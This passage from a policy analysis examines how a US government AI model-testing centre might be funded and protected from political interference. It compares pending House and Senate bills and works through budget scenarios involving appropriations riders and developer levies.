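That November the Justice Department argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw any money. The 2010 law refers to the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department read as profits, and the Federal Reserve had been running losses. A federal judge rejected this reading at the end of December. In January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million.

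The arrangement kept the bureau's money out of the annual spending bills for 14 years, including when the House majority wanted to cut it. It failed when the person entitled to request the money did not want it. An AI evaluator funded this way would have the same weakness if a Commerce Secretary or President could replace its director at will.

Permanent funding would also be harder to pass. Congress's budget rules count it over ten years, so $30 million a year would appear as $300 million of new spending. Sponsors might have to find savings to offset it.

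### Four pending designs

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act as a single draft, which would have gone to as many as eight committees. They split it into 11 bills, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The two most relevant here, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), both omit the draft's fee-funded account.

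| | H.R. 9363, June text | S. 3952 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Test models, by agreement with developers | Develop voluntary methods and good practice | Test models and license private verifiers | Register developers and license private verifiers |
| Who leads | Director chosen by the Commerce Secretary | NIST's director sets up the centre | Director chosen by the Commerce Secretary | Under Secretary chosen by the Commerce Secretary |
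| Money | Annual appropriations | No sum named for the centre | Appropriations and fees | Registration fee, no sum authorised |
| Publishing model tests | Optional | No duty | No duty | Developers publish outside reviews |
| Expiry | Five years | None for the centre | Three years | None |

None of the four protects the person in charge from dismissal, so Collin Burns's removal after four days would have been equally lawful under any of them. H.R. 9363 does require the Secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months of enactment, but it sets no penalty for leaving the post empty.

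The bills would not require the centre to start disclosing its results either. H.R. 9363 lets the director publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". The Great American draft requires only periodic summaries of what private auditors found. S. 3952 lets a company decide which of the material it provides is confidential. Only that company and the centre may see the confidential material, so the centre could not show it even to the National Security Agency.

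Both H.R. 9363 and the draft also forbid the centre to publish information from a company without that company's consent. A score the centre measured itself probably does not count as information from the company, but a company that had given access to the model could argue that it does. A drafter could avoid the dispute by requiring the director to publish each evaluation within 90 days, except for details that would help someone misuse the model, and by stating that test results can be published without the company's consent.

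H.R. 9363 authorises money for the centre through fiscal 2032, but if it became law in December 2026, the centre's statute would end in December 2031, less than three months into that fiscal year. The House Science Committee added duties covering AI agents, explaining how models work, and AI systems that do AI research, but did not raise the authorised sum to pay for them. Roll Call reported that Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher sum but did not want it to endanger the bill.

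The FRONTIER Act moves much of the work outside government. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier to assess how they handle catastrophic risks at least every six months. Developers would publish these assessments with redactions. They would also pay for them, so appropriators could not stop the assessments by cutting the centre's budget.

But appropriators could stop them from starting. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take on the work. A rider forbidding spending on licensing verifiers would postpone that duty indefinitely. The bill also requires a simpler yearly audit of whether large developers follow their own safety plans. Those audits need no licence, so the rider would not affect them.

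The FRONTIER Act's fee covers only the cost of registering developers, and the bill does not let the Under Secretary spend the money without an appropriation. Everything else would depend on the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) appropriations bill.

These texts may soon be out of date. Obernolte told Saxena that the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January will have to start again.

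### The case against insulation

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in the CFPB case, objected that the bureau could pay for its own programme without effective control by Congress. This objection is serious for an agency that can fine a bank, but weaker for the centre, which cannot fine anyone or block a release. Congress could still hold hearings, and GAO could audit the centre's spending. But these checks are slow, and officials lose much less by ignoring a hearing than by ignoring the people who write next year's budget.

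Insulating an evaluator's budget from Congress may also leave the executive with more control over the evaluator. At present, an appropriator who wants the centre to resume publishing its reports can make funding conditional on publication. If the centre had permanent funding, Congress would have to pass a separate law to get the same leverage. Most of these designs protect an evaluator mainly from one branch, but it needs protection from both.

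Fees create another source of pressure. If five developers paid equal shares of $100 million, losing one would cost the centre $20 million unless the others paid more. The companies would have the money and motive to contest the rates, and might threaten to do so after an unwelcome finding. Congress can reduce this danger by fixing the formula in law for several years and giving payers no say in which tests the centre runs. Tax funding does not prevent industry pressure either. Back surgeons paid no fees to the health research agency AHCPR, but they could still attack it through Congress.

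The last argument is that an agency that doesn't need appropriators may have few defenders among them. Members defend programmes they funded and can take credit for. When the CFPB came under attack in 2025, no appropriations subcommittee had CFPB funding in its own bill to protect. The FDA has kept allies even though it gets some of its money from fees, probably because patients and companies both want quick reviews, and because its money still passes through the annual appropriations bill. Some developers might defend an AI evaluator for similar reasons, as OpenAI has done so far.

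### Two designs and one hostile subcommittee

Suppose the centre has a founding statute and $30 million a year. Fixed costs take $5 million and each testing team costs $2.5 million, so it can run ten teams. In the annual design, all the money comes from the CJS bill. In the mixed design, $15 million comes from the bill and $15 million from a levy on developers, which the centre can spend without an appropriation. The last column adds a condition like the FDA's, under which the centre must refund the levy if its appropriation falls below $15 million.

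| What happens | Annual design | Mixed design | Mixed design with the FDA's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 million, 10 teams | $30 million, 10 teams | $30 million, 10 teams |
| Congress halves the appropriation | $15 million, 4 teams | $22.5 million, 7 teams | $7.5 million, 1 team |
| Congress ends the appropriation | Nothing | $15 million, 4 teams | Nothing |
| The director stops collecting the levy | $30 million, 10 teams | $15 million, 4 teams | $15 million, 4 teams |

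Suppose the subcommittee wants to end the centre's biological tests, which one team carries out. It could add a rider forbidding the centre to spend money "made available by this Act" on those tests. Under the annual design, the tests would stop once any money left from earlier years ran out. Under the mixed design, the centre could pay for that team from the levy and use its appropriation for its other teams. If the rider covered money made available by "this or any other Act", the tests would have to stop under both designs.

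The chair might prefer to telephone the managers. Suppose the call leads them to think that continuing the tests adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing the whole appropriation. Under the annual design, the average loss is $3 million, more than the $2.5 million the team costs, so managers who cared only about the budget would drop the tests. Under the mixed design, that loss is $1.5 million, so they would keep the tests.

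The FDA's condition removes this advantage. Losing the appropriation would again mean losing all $30 million, so the average loss would return to $3 million. The condition protects the FDA because drug companies need its reviews and will lobby to prevent a cut. But AI developers can release a model without the centre's tests, and some might be glad to get their money back. As long as testing is voluntary, a drafter who fears a hostile chair should leave the condition out, even though Congress might then let the levy replace tax money.
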